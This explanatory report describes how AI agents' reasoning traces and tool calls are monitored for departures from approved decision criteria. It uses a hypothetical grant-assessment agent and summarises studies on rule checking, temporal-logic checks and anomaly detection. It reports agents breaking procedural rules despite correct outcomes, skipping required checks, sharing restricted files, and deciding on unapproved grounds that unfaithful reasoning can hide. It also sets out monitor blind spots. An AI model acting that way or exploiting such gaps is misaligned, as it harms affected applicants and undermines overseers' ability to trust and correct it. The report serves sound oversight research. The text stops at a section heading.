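# Monitoring AI Agents' Reasoning for Departures from Approved Decision Criteria

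## What is being monitored, and what counts as a departure?

Monitoring an AI agent's reasoning means reading the text the agent produces as it works and flagging any step that is unusual or based on grounds nobody approved. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in several steps, using tools and acting on the results. Researchers have tested agents on jobs that an organisation would normally give to a clerk with a rulebook, such as cancelling flights, exchanging goods for shoppers and getting an insurer to pay for a patient's walker.

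An organisation that lets an AI agent make decisions often writes down the grounds on which the agent may decide, called its approved criteria, and any order in which it must take the steps. But developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. A monitor is a program or model that examines an agent's runs and raises alarms. According to the paper, it is now common to use a large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, as the monitor.

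### The record of a run

Suppose a city uses an agent to assess applications for hardship grants. The city has approved four criteria: the applicant must have an income below a limit, live in the city, have complete documents, and have had no grant in the past twelve months. Before deciding, the agent must also confirm the address in the residents' register and search the register of past grants.

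The full record of such a run is its trajectory. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, write a trajectory as an instruction followed by a series of triples:

T = {I, (r₁, a₁, o₁), (r₂, a₂, o₂), …, (rₙ, aₙ, oₙ)}

I is the instruction. At each step the agent writes a thought r, takes an action a on the basis of that thought, and receives an observation o, which is whatever the tool or database sends back. For one grant application, with the instruction "assess this application", a proper run might look like this:

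| Step | Thought (r) | Action (a) | Observation (o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the form and the attached papers. | Open the file | Income $19,400 against a limit of $24,000; local address; all papers attached |
| 2 | Income and documents are fine. Residence needs confirming. | Search the residents' register | Address confirmed |
| 3 | I still have to rule out a recent grant. | Search the register of past grants | Nothing in the past twelve months |
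| 4 | All four criteria hold. | Approve | Decision saved |

Together, the thoughts make up the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought. Real traces are much longer and less direct than this one, but they have the same structure.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, point out that ordinary trajectory logs record tools and their parameters but not whether the agent's statements matched the data it had seen or whether its actions fitted the policy, which an auditor needs to know. They therefore compare the data the agent received with the data it reported, the policy with what the agent said about it, the policy with what the agent did, and the actions the agent claimed with the actions it took. If the grant agent writes "register checked" but the action column contains no search, the last comparison reveals the discrepancy.

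### Three departures, one correct answer

A departure is a decision that rests on an unapproved ground, omits a required one, or skips a required step. With small changes to the run, the application in the table can illustrate all three.

In one version, the agent approves the claim because the address is in a neighbourhood where past claims were mostly genuine, a ground the city never approved. In another, the agent forgets the twelve-month rule, so it never mentions the rule in its reasoning or opens the register of past grants. In a third, the agent considers residence but takes the address from the form without searching the residents' register, so the criterion appears in its reasoning but the required check is missing.

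This applicant qualifies, so every version ends in the same approval and the same database entry, and someone who audits only the decisions will find nothing wrong. Using neighbourhood does harm when a second applicant with identical finances but a different postcode is refused. The forgotten criterion is even harder to notice from results, because most applicants have not had a recent grant. If three in a hundred have, an agent that ignores the rule is still right on that point for the other ninety-seven. Failing to check the address affects the decision only when an applicant gives a false one.

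*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) measures how often agents break procedural rules even when they reach the required outcomes. It has 47 simulated cases, based on real patient-advocacy work, in which an agent deals with insurers, clinics and suppliers on a patient's behalf. Each of 14 models attempted every case three times. A deterministic program, not an AI judge, checked each action as the agent took it to see whether the agent had permission, whether it had evidence, and whether the case prohibited the action. Of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke at least one procedural rule. The agent lacked a necessary permission in 164 of these runs, acted or sent a message without evidence in 126, and did something prohibited in 88, with some runs failing in more than one way. Claude Opus 5 reached all the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs but passed every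 check in only 52.5%.

The 28% figure may overstate the agents' misconduct in one way and understate it in another. The case file that each agent worked from did not list the permission rules, so some agents may have broken rules they had to infer, which is a milder fault than ignoring a written rule. But the cases also contain 134 conduct rules that call for judgement, which Vasudevan and colleagues did not grade, so a run could pass every check and still break one of them.

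Cao and colleagues studied agents that did have access to the policy. They re-examined runs on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that scores the final state of a database, and found that between 27% and 78% of the reported successes involved violations. They call these "corrupt successes". The upper end of that range deserves some caution. The models (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) are no longer recent, and GPT-5 judged all three, including itself. The test also disqualified runs in which the agent failed to answer a customer's question, which is poor service but not a departure from decision criteria.

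What a monitor counts as a departure can depend heavily on where its rules come from. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes an airline agent that helped a customer with seven reservations find and cancel two that clashed with others. The benchmark gave the run full marks. The paper's checking tool, AgentPex, marked it down, partly because the agent never looked the bookings up again to confirm the cancellations. That check is sensible, since a tool call can fail without an error message. But it came from a plan AgentPex had generated from the customer's request, not from the rules it had extracted from the airline's policy. AgentPex also flagged the agent's remark that the customer's itinerary "now makes more sense". Sharma and colleagues report that, across 424 customer-service runs, the tool found violations that scoring by outcome alone had missed. The airline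 case suggests that these violations mix serious omissions with matters of style. For a city that wants to know whether its agent followed four criteria, the narrower count in *BABA-Bench* is the better guide.

### What a monitor can read

The program behind *BABA-Bench* checks actions, so it can detect that an agent didn't search a register, but not that the neighbourhood influenced its decision. The agent has to read the address because residence is an approved criterion, so a run in which the neighbourhood influences the decision can contain the same searches, in the same order, as a proper run. Any difference would appear only in the agent's reasoning.

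UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists what an overseer can monitor. External actions are what the agent does in the world, such as searches, messages, payments and the decision itself. The chain of thought is the text the agent writes as it works out what to do. Activations are the numbers its neural network computes internally as it processes text. People cannot read them directly, but researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect patterns in them. When several agents share a job, an overseer can also monitor the messages between them.

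Monitors often combine these. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's internal use of its own models. Its layers, from lowest to highest, are activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) defines a monitor of reasoning text as an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought, along with other relevant information, and flags suspicious or potentially harmful interactions. The paper's case for reading the chain of thought rests partly on how language models are usually designed. A long enough series of dependent reasoning steps has to pass through the written text, because the model has nowhere else to keep its intermediate results. On hard tasks, some of the real reasoning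 therefore has to appear in the text. But deciding a hardship grant by comparing an income with a limit takes very little working memory, and an agent could let the neighbourhood sway it without writing a word about it. The paper also calls reasoning traces incomplete representations of the process behind an answer. Everything a monitor infers from a trace depends on its faithfulness, which is the extent to which it states what actually produced the decision.

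UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is functioning as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Monitorability depends on the agent as well as the monitor, because the same monitor may do well on an agent that writes everything down and badly on one that does not.

### Unusual and forbidden

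A monitor that reads all of this still needs some way of picking out the runs that matter. One tempting approach is to look for the odd ones. An anomaly is a trajectory that is unlikely given past trajectories, and this is a different property from being a departure. A run can have either without the other:

| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | The agent checks all four criteria and approves a resident with a low income. | The agent marks down applicants from one neighbourhood, week after week. |
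| Unusual | A fire has destroyed the applicant's papers, and the agent accepts a sworn statement, as the city's written rules allow. | On a single occasion, the agent refuses an applicant because of the spelling in the covering letter. |

The fire case may come up twice a year, which makes it a statistical anomaly, but it is entirely proper. The neighbourhood habit is more worrying because it is improper but can be common. If the agent has relied on neighbourhood since its first week, the habit will appear throughout its past runs, and a detector trained on those runs will treat it as ordinary. Only the spelling case counts as a departure under both approaches, because the run is both rare and wrong.

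Researchers use the term "anomaly" loosely. Liu and colleagues apply it to faulty steps: reasoning errors, redundant loops, and continuing after the task is finished. By their definition, a needless loop is an anomaly even if nearly every run contains one. Their detector learns from examples with labelled errors, so it is closer to checking for known faults than to measuring rarity.

### Two strategies from computer security

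Security researchers encountered the same distinction decades ago, when they began looking for intruders in the logs of shared computers. According to the timeline in *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter on intrusion detection, James Anderson wrote in 1980 that audit records could reveal misuse. Dorothy Denning then supplied the model that most later work builds on, in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (conference version 1986, journal version 1987). She hypothesised that anyone who exploits a system's weaknesses will use the system abnormally. A program could therefore build a profile of each user's normal behaviour (when they log in, which commands they run, which files they open) and compare new activity with it.

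The research institute SRI built a system along these lines, the Intrusion-Detection Expert System. *IDES* (Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues, 1988) describes a prototype that learned the behaviour patterns of users and remote machines over time and detected deviations as they occurred. The same textbook timeline credits the system as the first to combine statistical and rule-based techniques. Both strategies are still in use. Matching compares activity with descriptions of known violations, so it can find only violations that somebody has described. Modelling normal behaviour needs no such descriptions and may catch new violations, but it assumes that violations will look unusual.

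*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) sets out the standing objection to that assumption. It asks why machine-learning detectors, so popular in research, were so rare in working networks. One reason it gives is that network traffic varies enormously, so harmless oddities turn up all the time. Another is what it calls a semantic gap: the detector reports a deviation from the normal, but the person who receives the alarm needs to know whether it is an attack. Similarly, a grant office clerk who received an alarm about the sworn statement would learn that the case is rare, but would still have to check the written rules to find out whether it matters.

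Denning's hypothesis arguably fits an agent less well than an intruder. When a stranger breaks into an account, their behaviour stands out against a profile built from the rightful owner's. The profile of the agent that leans on neighbourhood is built from the agent's own behaviour, so its use of neighbourhood may not stand out.

Any monitor can miss departures or raise false alarms. Its miss rate is the share of departures that raise no alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of proper decisions that raise one. Suppose an agent decides 1,000 applications and 20 of those decisions are departures. A monitor that catches 15 of the 20 has a miss rate of 25%. If it also raises alarms on 49 of the 980 proper decisions, its false-alarm rate is 5%. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, depends on both rates and on how common departures are.

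The city has one advantage over the people who guarded those early networks, who could list known attacks but had no complete list of legitimate behaviour. The city has a short written list of permitted grounds, and anything else that decides a case is a departure, so nobody needs to list improper reasons such as "neighbourhood" or "spelling" in advance. The monitor must still recognise a ground when the agent uses one, perhaps in half a sentence and in words that the criteria do not contain.

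## How are written decision criteria turned into checks?

Turning criteria into checks takes four steps: collecting the rules that bind the agent, splitting them into single yes-or-no questions, working out which questions a short program can answer and which need judgement, and running all of them on the trajectory. For a city with four criteria and two compulsory searches, one person could do the first three steps in an afternoon. Larger deployments have far more rules. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) estimates that New York City's chatbot for advising businesses had to respect about 2,100 legal provisions, most of them irrelevant to any one query. The figure is rough because a language model listed the laws and the total was extrapolated from a sample of 30.

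### Collecting the rules

An organisation with that many rules may want a model to do the collecting. AgentPex, the tool that objected to the airline agent's remark about the itinerary, collects rules from the agent's own instructions. A language model reads the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, along with the descriptions of the agent's tools. It looks for four types of rule:

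- output rules, on what the agent may say and when it must ask for confirmation
- transition rules, on the order of steps, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing an account
- forbidden edges, which are pairs of tool calls that must never follow one another
- argument rules, on the values the agent may enter into a tool call

Sharma and colleagues instruct the model to extract only rules the text states outright. For the airline, the model extracted 68 output rules and 36 transition rules.

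They also checked the extraction by hand on the telecom part of the benchmark. Of ten extracted rules, nine matched the prompt fully and one had lost a condition. Of ten passages picked from the prompts, the extraction had captured nine. Both samples are small, and a lost condition can cause serious errors. If "accept a sworn statement when a fire has destroyed the papers" becomes "accept a sworn statement", the city's monitor will accept one from anyone.

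Separate model calls then compare each run with the extracted rules. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the benchmark scored as perfect, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation. Of the 723 violations in the Claude runs, 449 involved writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which rarely causes harm. The checks also found seven cases in which another model, o4-mini, skipped a required identity check before changing an account. A model can extract both rules from a prompt, but the organisation still has to decide which of them should trigger an alarm when broken.

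### One question at a time

Pitis and colleagues want each question to be narrow enough for a human auditor to answer from the record alone. "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?" is narrow enough. Whether a response complies with every relevant securities regulation is not, so someone has to break that question up first. The grant rules might break up like this:

| Rule | Question | What settles it |
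|---|---|---|
| Income below the limit | Is the income on the form below the limit? | Code compares two numbers. |
| Lives in the city | Did the residents' register confirm the address? | Code reads the register's reply. |
| Complete documents | Is every paper on the city's list attached? | Code compares two lists. |
| No recent grant | Did the register of past grants show no payment in the past twelve months? | Code compares dates. |
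| Searches come first | Did both register searches come before the decision? | Code checks the order of the tool calls. |
| Sworn statements | If a paper is missing, does the statement give a reason the rules accept? | A reader judges. |
| No other grounds | Is every reason the agent gives for its decision one of the four criteria? | A reader judges. |

Approvals and refusals need different tests. An approval is proper only if all four criteria are met, while a refusal is proper if the agent based it on a criterion that was not met. A program that required all four criteria to be met in every case would flag every correct refusal.

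Only the check in the last row can detect an agent that favours certain neighbourhoods, and only if the agent writes that reason down. A program cannot do this check by searching for the word "neighbourhood", because the agent might write "this part of town" or name a street. This check is also the most likely to be left out, because the criteria list only what counts, and someone who turns them into questions line by line may never add a question about whether the agent relied on anything else.

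Splitting each rule into several questions helps some monitors and harms others. Pitis and colleagues tested this on DynaBench, a set of conversations in which an agent has to follow a list of rules. They measured F1, which combines precision with the share of violations caught and has a maximum of 1. When they kept the same trained verifier but replaced the split questions with a single question per rule, F1 fell from 0.850 to 0.727, partly because several questions give more chances to notice a violation. Gemma 4 26B, a larger general-purpose model, scored 0.922 with the rules in their original wording but 0.807 with the split questions, because splitting made it less likely to report a failure. The city should therefore test its questions on the monitor that will use them.

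### Which questions can code settle?

Code takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, so it should handle every question it can. Deciding which questions need a model looks easy for seven rows, but it gets harder when thousands of rules arrive from outside and nobody has time to sort them. The obvious shortcut is to have a model do the sorting.

Rhodes (2026) tested whether models can tell which questions to send to code and which to a judge model in *Not Self-Decidable*. A question counts as decidable if a fixed procedure, applied to stated facts, returns the exact answer without interpretation. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Checking the deadline takes only arithmetic on two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement. If a model wrongly sends "material" to code, the code may clear every disclosure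 that mentions a conflict, with no further review. If it wrongly sends the deadline to a judge model, the firm pays for a model call to compare two dates.

Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B) labelled 832 conditions from six collections, producing about 22,000 labels across variations in the instructions and wording. Rhodes measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.92 to 0.99 on clear cases, but only 0.20 to 0.50 on 231 conditions taken from the EU AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which oversees American brokers. GPT-4o labelled 41 of these 231 conditions decidable, compared with 145 for Llama.

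No model was consistently the most cautious. On the regulatory text, GPT-4o sent only 1% of the judgement questions to code. On 73 conditions from the rules of a working credit agent, it sent 71% of the judgement questions to code, more than any of the other three models. The 71% is based on 24 questions, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size. Rhodes suggests that agent rules read as mechanical because they name data fields such as "customer consent logged".

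The "correct" labels for the regulatory text also came from a language model. But the collapse in agreement does not depend on those labels, and it appeared again on 53 FINRA rules that one person had sorted by hand (kappa 0.34 to 0.48). The age of the models is a bigger concern. Rhodes later added a small reasoning model, which sent 92% of the credit agent's judgement questions to code, but did not test the strongest models of late 2026.

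More detailed instructions made the models agree more often but did not make them much more accurate. Adding a decision procedure and worked examples cut the share of disputed conditions in the EU AI Act by 30.9 percentage points. But across the regulatory text, when the models became unanimous only after receiving the new instructions, they were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% when they had agreed without them.

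Rhodes's remedy, called COVER, treats unanimity as a nomination only. If all four models call a condition decidable, a model writes the actual check, and the check has to pass four tests:

1. It must do more than hand the whole question back to the model that fills in its inputs.
2. It must read only records that the agent cannot write.
3. Its answer must change when someone changes the relevant facts.
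4. Its answer must stay the same when someone rewords the record without changing the facts.

The rule about who writes the record is useful well beyond COVER. If the grant agent ticks a box marked "residence confirmed", a check that reads the box can confirm only that the agent ticked it. The check should instead read the register's own log of searches.

COVER's caution means it misses many conditions that code could check. On the regulatory text, unanimity alone was correct for 97.0% of the conditions it picked, but it found only 20.9% of those that code could have settled. On the credit agent's rules, unanimity alone sent 41 of the 73 conditions to code, seven of them wrongly. Adding the tests on the written checks cut this to 20 conditions, three of them wrong. Precision rose only from 82.9% to 85.0%, while the number of correctly automated conditions fell from 34 to 17, out of 49 that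 code could have handled. Rhodes concedes that this misses the paper's target of beating unanimity's precision while automating about as much.

Before settling on these tests, Rhodes tried accepting any check whose verdicts matched those of a reference model. Checks that matched well on one set of cases also matched well on new ones, but Rhodes found that this agreement did not show whether the condition was decidable, because a program can copy a model's guesses. For a short list like the city's, it is safer for a person to sort the questions once.

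### Checking the order of steps

Rules about order suit code well, because the trajectory already lists the agent's actions in sequence. Linear temporal logic is a standard notation for such rules. Two of its operators are G, "at every step", and F, "at this step or some later one". Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use a version of this logic to write rules about an agent's tool calls. One of their examples is

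G(search → F cite)

which means that every search must eventually lead to a citation.

The city wants a document check before every approval. It would be a mistake to copy the pattern above and write G(approve → F check), because an agent that approved first and opened the papers afterwards would satisfy it. The rule needs another operator, W, for "weak until":

for every application x: ¬approve(x) W check(x)

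The sign ¬ means "not". The formula forbids approving application x until x has been checked, and forbids it altogether if x is never checked. The x matters when one run covers several applications. Without it, opening one applicant's papers would satisfy the formula for every later approval.

In the proper run from the hardship-grant example, the agent opens the file and its papers at step 1 and approves at step 4, so the rule holds. If the agent instead approved at step 2 and opened the papers at step 3, it would break the rule at step 2, and nothing it did later could repair that. A program that examines each call before it takes effect can therefore stop the approval. If a rule requires a letter to the applicant after every approval, the program can't establish a violation until the run ends, because the agent might still send the letter. Elkoussy and Perez check rules of this sort after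 the run is over.

Seven models attempted synthetic tasks with up to 50 required tool calls. Every model did worst at calling tools in the right order, passing between 11% and 69% of the checks on overall sequence. The models did much better at choosing the right tool and filling in its arguments. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct final answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the sequence checks.

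Elkoussy and Perez also had the program block an offending call with a warning, but let the call through if the agent repeated it. Compliance rose in five of the seven models and fell slightly in two strong ones. When the program instead ended the run after three violations of the same rule, four models did worse than under either of the other arrangements, since an agent cannot recover from a mistake once its run has stopped. The tools in these tasks only did arithmetic, so the rates may not apply to real office work.

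AgentLTL sums up a run in a compliance score:

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules ÷ total weight of all the rules)

If the city had six rules of equal weight and the agent broke one, the score would be 0.83. Such a score is useful for training, and Elkoussy and Perez used it to improve a small model. It would be misleading as an alarm, because 0.83 seems high even if the agent broke the rule against paying before checking. AgentLTL also does not examine the agent's thoughts, so, like the program behind *BABA-Bench*, it cannot detect when the agent relies on an unapproved ground.

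### Judging many questions at once

The questions that require reading usually go to a language model, and the computation needed grows with the number of questions. Asking 1,000 questions in separate calls can mean processing the same case file 1,000 times. The verifier built by Pitis and colleagues processes the context and the agent's text once, stores the result, and attaches each question to it as a separate branch. Each question is answered using the case but not the other questions, so adding questions doesn't change a verdict. On a single H100, a data-centre chip, the version with 4 billion parameters answered 1,000 questions about a text of roughly 4,000 tokens (about 3,000 words) in 1.81 seconds.

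Each verdict is yes, no or not applicable. Without the last option, the verifier would have to give a yes or a no on the sworn-statement rule even for an applicant with no missing papers. But the verifier uses "not applicable" both when the rule does not concern the case, which requires no action, and when the record has too little information to tell, which someone should look into. Pitis and colleagues suggest asking a separate question about the precondition, such as "Is any paper missing?"

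The verifier was trained on about 394,000 examples, all labelled by AI models. Two models judged each example, and a third broke ties. Three of the paper's authors then labelled 75 examples without seeing the models' answers, and 69 of these were usable for comparison. The training labels matched the authors' majority label on 88.4% of the 69, and on 95.8% of those where all three authors agreed. This audit was small, and the authors were not independent of the project. They had also confirmed nine labels as wrong, and a verifier trained on those labels repeated all nine errors.

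Pitis and colleagues trained the verifier further for each of three tests. The governance test has invented conversations and 52 questions drawn from five sets of rules, including the EU's data protection law. The insurance test has 50 real calls about patients' benefits and 417 questions, such as whether the caller asked for a reference number. DynaBench has 543 conversations with about 14 rules each. The table gives each model's precision and miss rate.

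| Test | Verifier: precision | Verifier: miss rate | Comparison model | Its precision | Its miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance, regulations seen in training | 83.8% | 12.6% | GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | 22.1% |
| Governance, with new regulations | 76.7% | 27.0% | GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 24.5% |
| Insurance calls | 82.4% | 24.9% | GPT-5.4 | 60.2% | 13.9% |
| DynaBench | 83.1% | 5.1% | Gemma 4 26B | 96.0% | 11.2% |

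On governance, the verifier gave the right verdict 88.8% of the time, against 83.9% for GPT-5.4. Part of that lead arose because the verifier could learn when each regulation applied from 2,247 training examples, while GPT-5.4 had to work it out from the question. When the test included regulations new to the verifier, its lead shrank from 4.9 to 2.2 percentage points (77.7% against 75.5%).

The most encouraging result is on DynaBench, where the verifier's F1 was 0.885 and it ranked the broken rule first in 97.6% of the failing conversations. When Gemma reviewed the verifier's three most likely violations, F1 rose to 0.946, higher than either model scored alone. However, each failing conversation had exactly one broken rule, which makes that rule easier to identify than in a messy real case.

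The insurance calls are the closest of the three to a grant office, since they are real and most of the questions concern procedure. The best version got 87.0% of verdicts right on them, but it was trained only on insurance data, without the 394,000 examples. The main verifier missed about a quarter of the violations and marked 19.4% of them as satisfied, mostly with high confidence. Sending only its uncertain verdicts to a person would therefore catch few of these errors. Pitis and colleagues recommend using the system for monitoring and escalating cases, but advise against letting it enforce rules alone.

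### Rules that arrive later

Every check described so far works only if the rule exists when the check runs. Suppose the city decides in June that no agent should ever have emailed an applicant's employer, and wants to know whether any did in the spring. It can have a model reread every stored trajectory, and repeat this for each new rule.

Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, tested a way to avoid rereading full trajectories for every policy. A writer model reads each trajectory once, without seeing any policy, and produces a ledger, a short factual account of the agent's actions and their results. When a new policy arrives, a reader model checks it against the ledger alone. The study covered 900 trajectories from three agent benchmarks and eight sets of policies. A reader with 12 billion parameters did at least as well with ledgers as with full trajectories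 on all eight sets, and significantly better on four. Checking eight policies one at a time took about a fifth as many tokens as rereading the trajectories, including the tokens used to write the ledger. For a single policy, rereading used slightly fewer tokens.

A summary can beat the original, and one likely reason is length. The trajectories in one benchmark had a median length of 27,800 tokens, while the target for the ledgers was about 1,100. The best ledgers were plain prose accounts, which kept each action together with its recipient, amount or file for 71% of the actions that Nagarajan and colleagues examined, compared with 30% for ledgers with fixed headings. One ledger with fixed headings combined ten purchases into a single line and left out the amount that a spending rule depended on.

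Ledgers did worse than rereading when the evidence was in long files or the wording of a message. This is a serious weakness for monitoring reasoning. These ledgers record actions, and for the longest trajectories the researchers had removed the agent's hidden reasoning before the writer received them. To catch decisions made on unapproved grounds, the city would need a writer that also records each reason the agent gives. It should keep the originals, because any fact the writer leaves out is missing from every later check.

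### When the facts are missing

A check can also fail because it covers too little of the run. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) found in *POLICYGUARD* that 29 of the 43 requirements in an airline's policy depended on the conversation or on earlier tool results. A program that examines only the pending action cannot determine whether these requirements are met. For example, the command to approve an application is the same whether or not the agent searched the register first.

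Kang and colleagues give the exact size of the loss. Let A be the pending action, H everything that came before it, and p the probability that the action complies, given both. If a program that sees only A has to estimate that probability, its lowest possible average squared error is

E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even with the full history. The second is the error added by not seeing the history. Suppose that half the approvals follow a proper search, half do not, and nothing else matters. With the history, p is always 1 or 0 and the error is zero. Without it, the best estimate is always 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25.

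They also tested this on a working verifier, which examined each booking or cancellation before it took effect. On tasks that required such a change, the agent succeeded in 26% of runs when the verifier could read the conversation. When the researchers hid the conversation from the verifier and changed nothing else, the agent succeeded in none of 104 runs.

Giving the monitor the whole trajectory fixes that problem, but some violations depend on facts that appear nowhere in the trajectory. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) presents PhantomPolicy, a benchmark built from such cases. In one, a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder holds a handbook, a set-up guide and a "Team Reference Sheet", and the agent shares all three. But the sheet contains pay guidance that only managers and the personnel department may see,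 and nothing in the folder listing reveals this.

The benchmark has 60 cases like this and 60 harmless ones. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, committed the violation in 90% to 98% of the risky cases. The models' instructions encouraged this by urging them to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions. When Wu and Gong added the organisation's general rules to the instructions, without saying which files or people the rules covered, violations fell from 95.3% to 40.7%, evidently because the rules made the models more cautious in general.

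The same gap affected monitors. A checker that searched the visible text for signs such as salary terms and sums of money judged 68.8% of runs correctly and missed about 60% of the violations. Sentinel, a checker that could also look up the hidden facts about each person and document, judged 93.0% correctly. The comparison somewhat favors Sentinel, because the text checker was a deliberately simple set of patterns, while Sentinel had a complete record of the hidden facts, along with rules written to cover the benchmark's own categories. Sentinel still missed 37 of 304 violations.

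This could happen at the grant office even if no one did anything wrong. Suppose another department paid an applicant a grant last week and the register does not list it yet. The agent searches the register, accurately reports that it found nothing, and approves someone who does not qualify. The answers to all the questions in the city's table support approval, so a monitor could detect the mistake only if it had access to the other department's payment records.

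## How does a detector learn what normal reasoning looks like?

A detector can also learn from an agent's past runs instead of from written criteria. It builds a statistical model of those runs, called a baseline, and scores each new run by how poorly it fits the baseline. The operator sets a threshold, usually after looking at the scores of runs known to be good, and any run that scores above it raises an alarm. Most published detectors model agents' actions, and few analyze agents' written reasoning.

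### Counting which step follows which

The simplest baseline is a table of how often one kind of step follows another. Suppose the grant agent has handled 1,000 applications and its steps fall into ten kinds. After opening the file, it went to the residents' register 979 times. It opened the rules on sworn statements once, because a fire had destroyed the applicant's papers. The other 20 times, it did something else, such as asking for a missing paper.

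The detector turns these counts into probabilities, adding one to each count so that a step it has never met gets a small probability instead of zero:

p(b after a) = (times b followed a + 1) ÷ (times anything followed a + number of kinds of step)

The residents' register therefore has p = 980/1,010 = 0.97, and the sworn-statement rules have p = 2/1,010 = 0.002. The score of a run is the sum of its surprises, in bits:

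S = Σ −log₂ p(step t after step t−1)

The usual step adds 0.04 bits to a run's score, and the unusual lookup adds 9. A proper run of four steps, each with p = 0.97, scores 0.18 bits. The fire case has one extra step and scores 9.1 bits, about fifty times as much, although the city's rules permit everything the agent did. If the agent makes the usual searches in the usual order but approves an application because of the neighbourhood, the run scores 0.18 bits, the same as a proper run.

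Adding the agent's reasons to the table would be of limited help. If every thought were labelled by the reason it relies on, and the agent had mentioned the neighbourhood in 40% of past decisions, another mention would have p = 0.4 and add only 1.3 bits. A remark about spelling would add about 10 bits if the agent had never made one before.

The table's probabilities also depend only on the preceding step, so the detector can miss skipped checks. Suppose the agent may search the two registers in either order and does each half the time. Every step after opening the file then has a probability of about 0.5. A proper run scores about three bits, while a run that omits one register scores about two, so the detector ranks the omission as more normal. A written rule requiring both searches would catch it.

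### Automata from real runs

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built baselines of this kind from twelve public collections of agent runs. They draw the table as an automaton, a diagram in which each state is the agent's latest kind of step and each arrow leads to a step that has followed it. The automata had 7 to 43 states and took at most about a tenth of a second to build. The method drops an arrow that occurs only once, unless it is the only way out of its state. This rule would delete the grant agent's lookup in the fire case.

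On the eight labelled collections of real runs, the automata rejected at least 99.9% of runs whose steps the researchers had shuffled. When the researchers instead deleted a single step, the automata rejected between 61% and 98% of the altered runs, depending on the collection. Deletions were harder to catch than insertions, substitutions or swaps. This weakness matters most for the city, because skipping a compulsory search is a deletion.

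Cho and colleagues then tried to predict which runs had failed at their task. Whether the automaton could replay a run did not help predict failure. Surprise scores were more useful, including the average over the run and the largest single surprise. A plain sum penalises long runs, since 200 routine steps at 0.04 bits each add up to 8 bits. The researchers combined these scores with other measurements, such as error rates in each state, and trained a classifier on runs labelled as successes or failures.

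AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The classifier's AUROC was 0.941 on telecom customer service, 0.894 on a collection labelled for safety and 0.799 on software repair. A simpler monitor, meant to stop failing software runs early, had an F1 of 0.904. This is slightly below the 0.914 that an alarm on every run would have scored, because 84.3% of those runs failed.

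*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on outcomes. It trains a small recurrent network, which carries a running summary from step to step, to estimate how likely a run is to fail soon. The network reads actions and observations, and its training labels come from how each run ended. With a threshold meant to allow alarms on 10% of successful runs, it caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failing runs on average, depending on the benchmark. Two older detectors of anomalies in computer logs caught between 8% and 56%. This suggests that training on known failures works better than anomaly detection for finding failures.

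In this training, a run that ends correctly counts as a success even if it breaks a rule. Huang and colleagues found such runs separately, by deriving an automaton from the network's own categories of events, checking it against five written rules for a retail agent, and confirming the violations in the original records. Of 265 successful runs, 21 had broken a rule.

### Measuring distance between texts

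Counting steps works because there are few kinds of step. Thoughts hardly ever repeat word for word, so a detector that reads them has to treat similar wordings as similar. An embedding model does this by turning a piece of text into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with related meanings lie close together. The detector can then measure how far a new text lies from the bulk of past ones. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

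D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the new embedding, μ is the average of the past embeddings, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction and how those variations are correlated. Dividing by Σ gives more weight to deviations in directions where past texts vary little.

Suppose reasoning traces are measured in two unrelated directions, how much they discuss income and how much they discuss places. Past traces vary a lot in the first (a standard deviation of 4) and little in the second (0.5). A new trace 2 units from the average in both directions is half a standard deviation out on income and four on places, so D = √(0.25 + 16) ≈ 4.0. Nearly all of that comes from the discussion of places, so the trace could stand out if the agent is judging by neighbourhood for the first time. But if the agent has discussed neighbourhoods all along, the spread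 in that direction is already wide and the same trace gets a low score.

Averaging the embeddings of a run's steps can also hide a single odd step. In a run of twenty steps, it moves the mean by only a twentieth of the distance between it and a normal step. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, ran three standard detectors on averaged embeddings and got F1 scores of 0.53, 0.55 and 0.69. Flagging every run in that test would have scored about 0.63, higher than two of the three detectors.

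### Rebuilding a run from a summary

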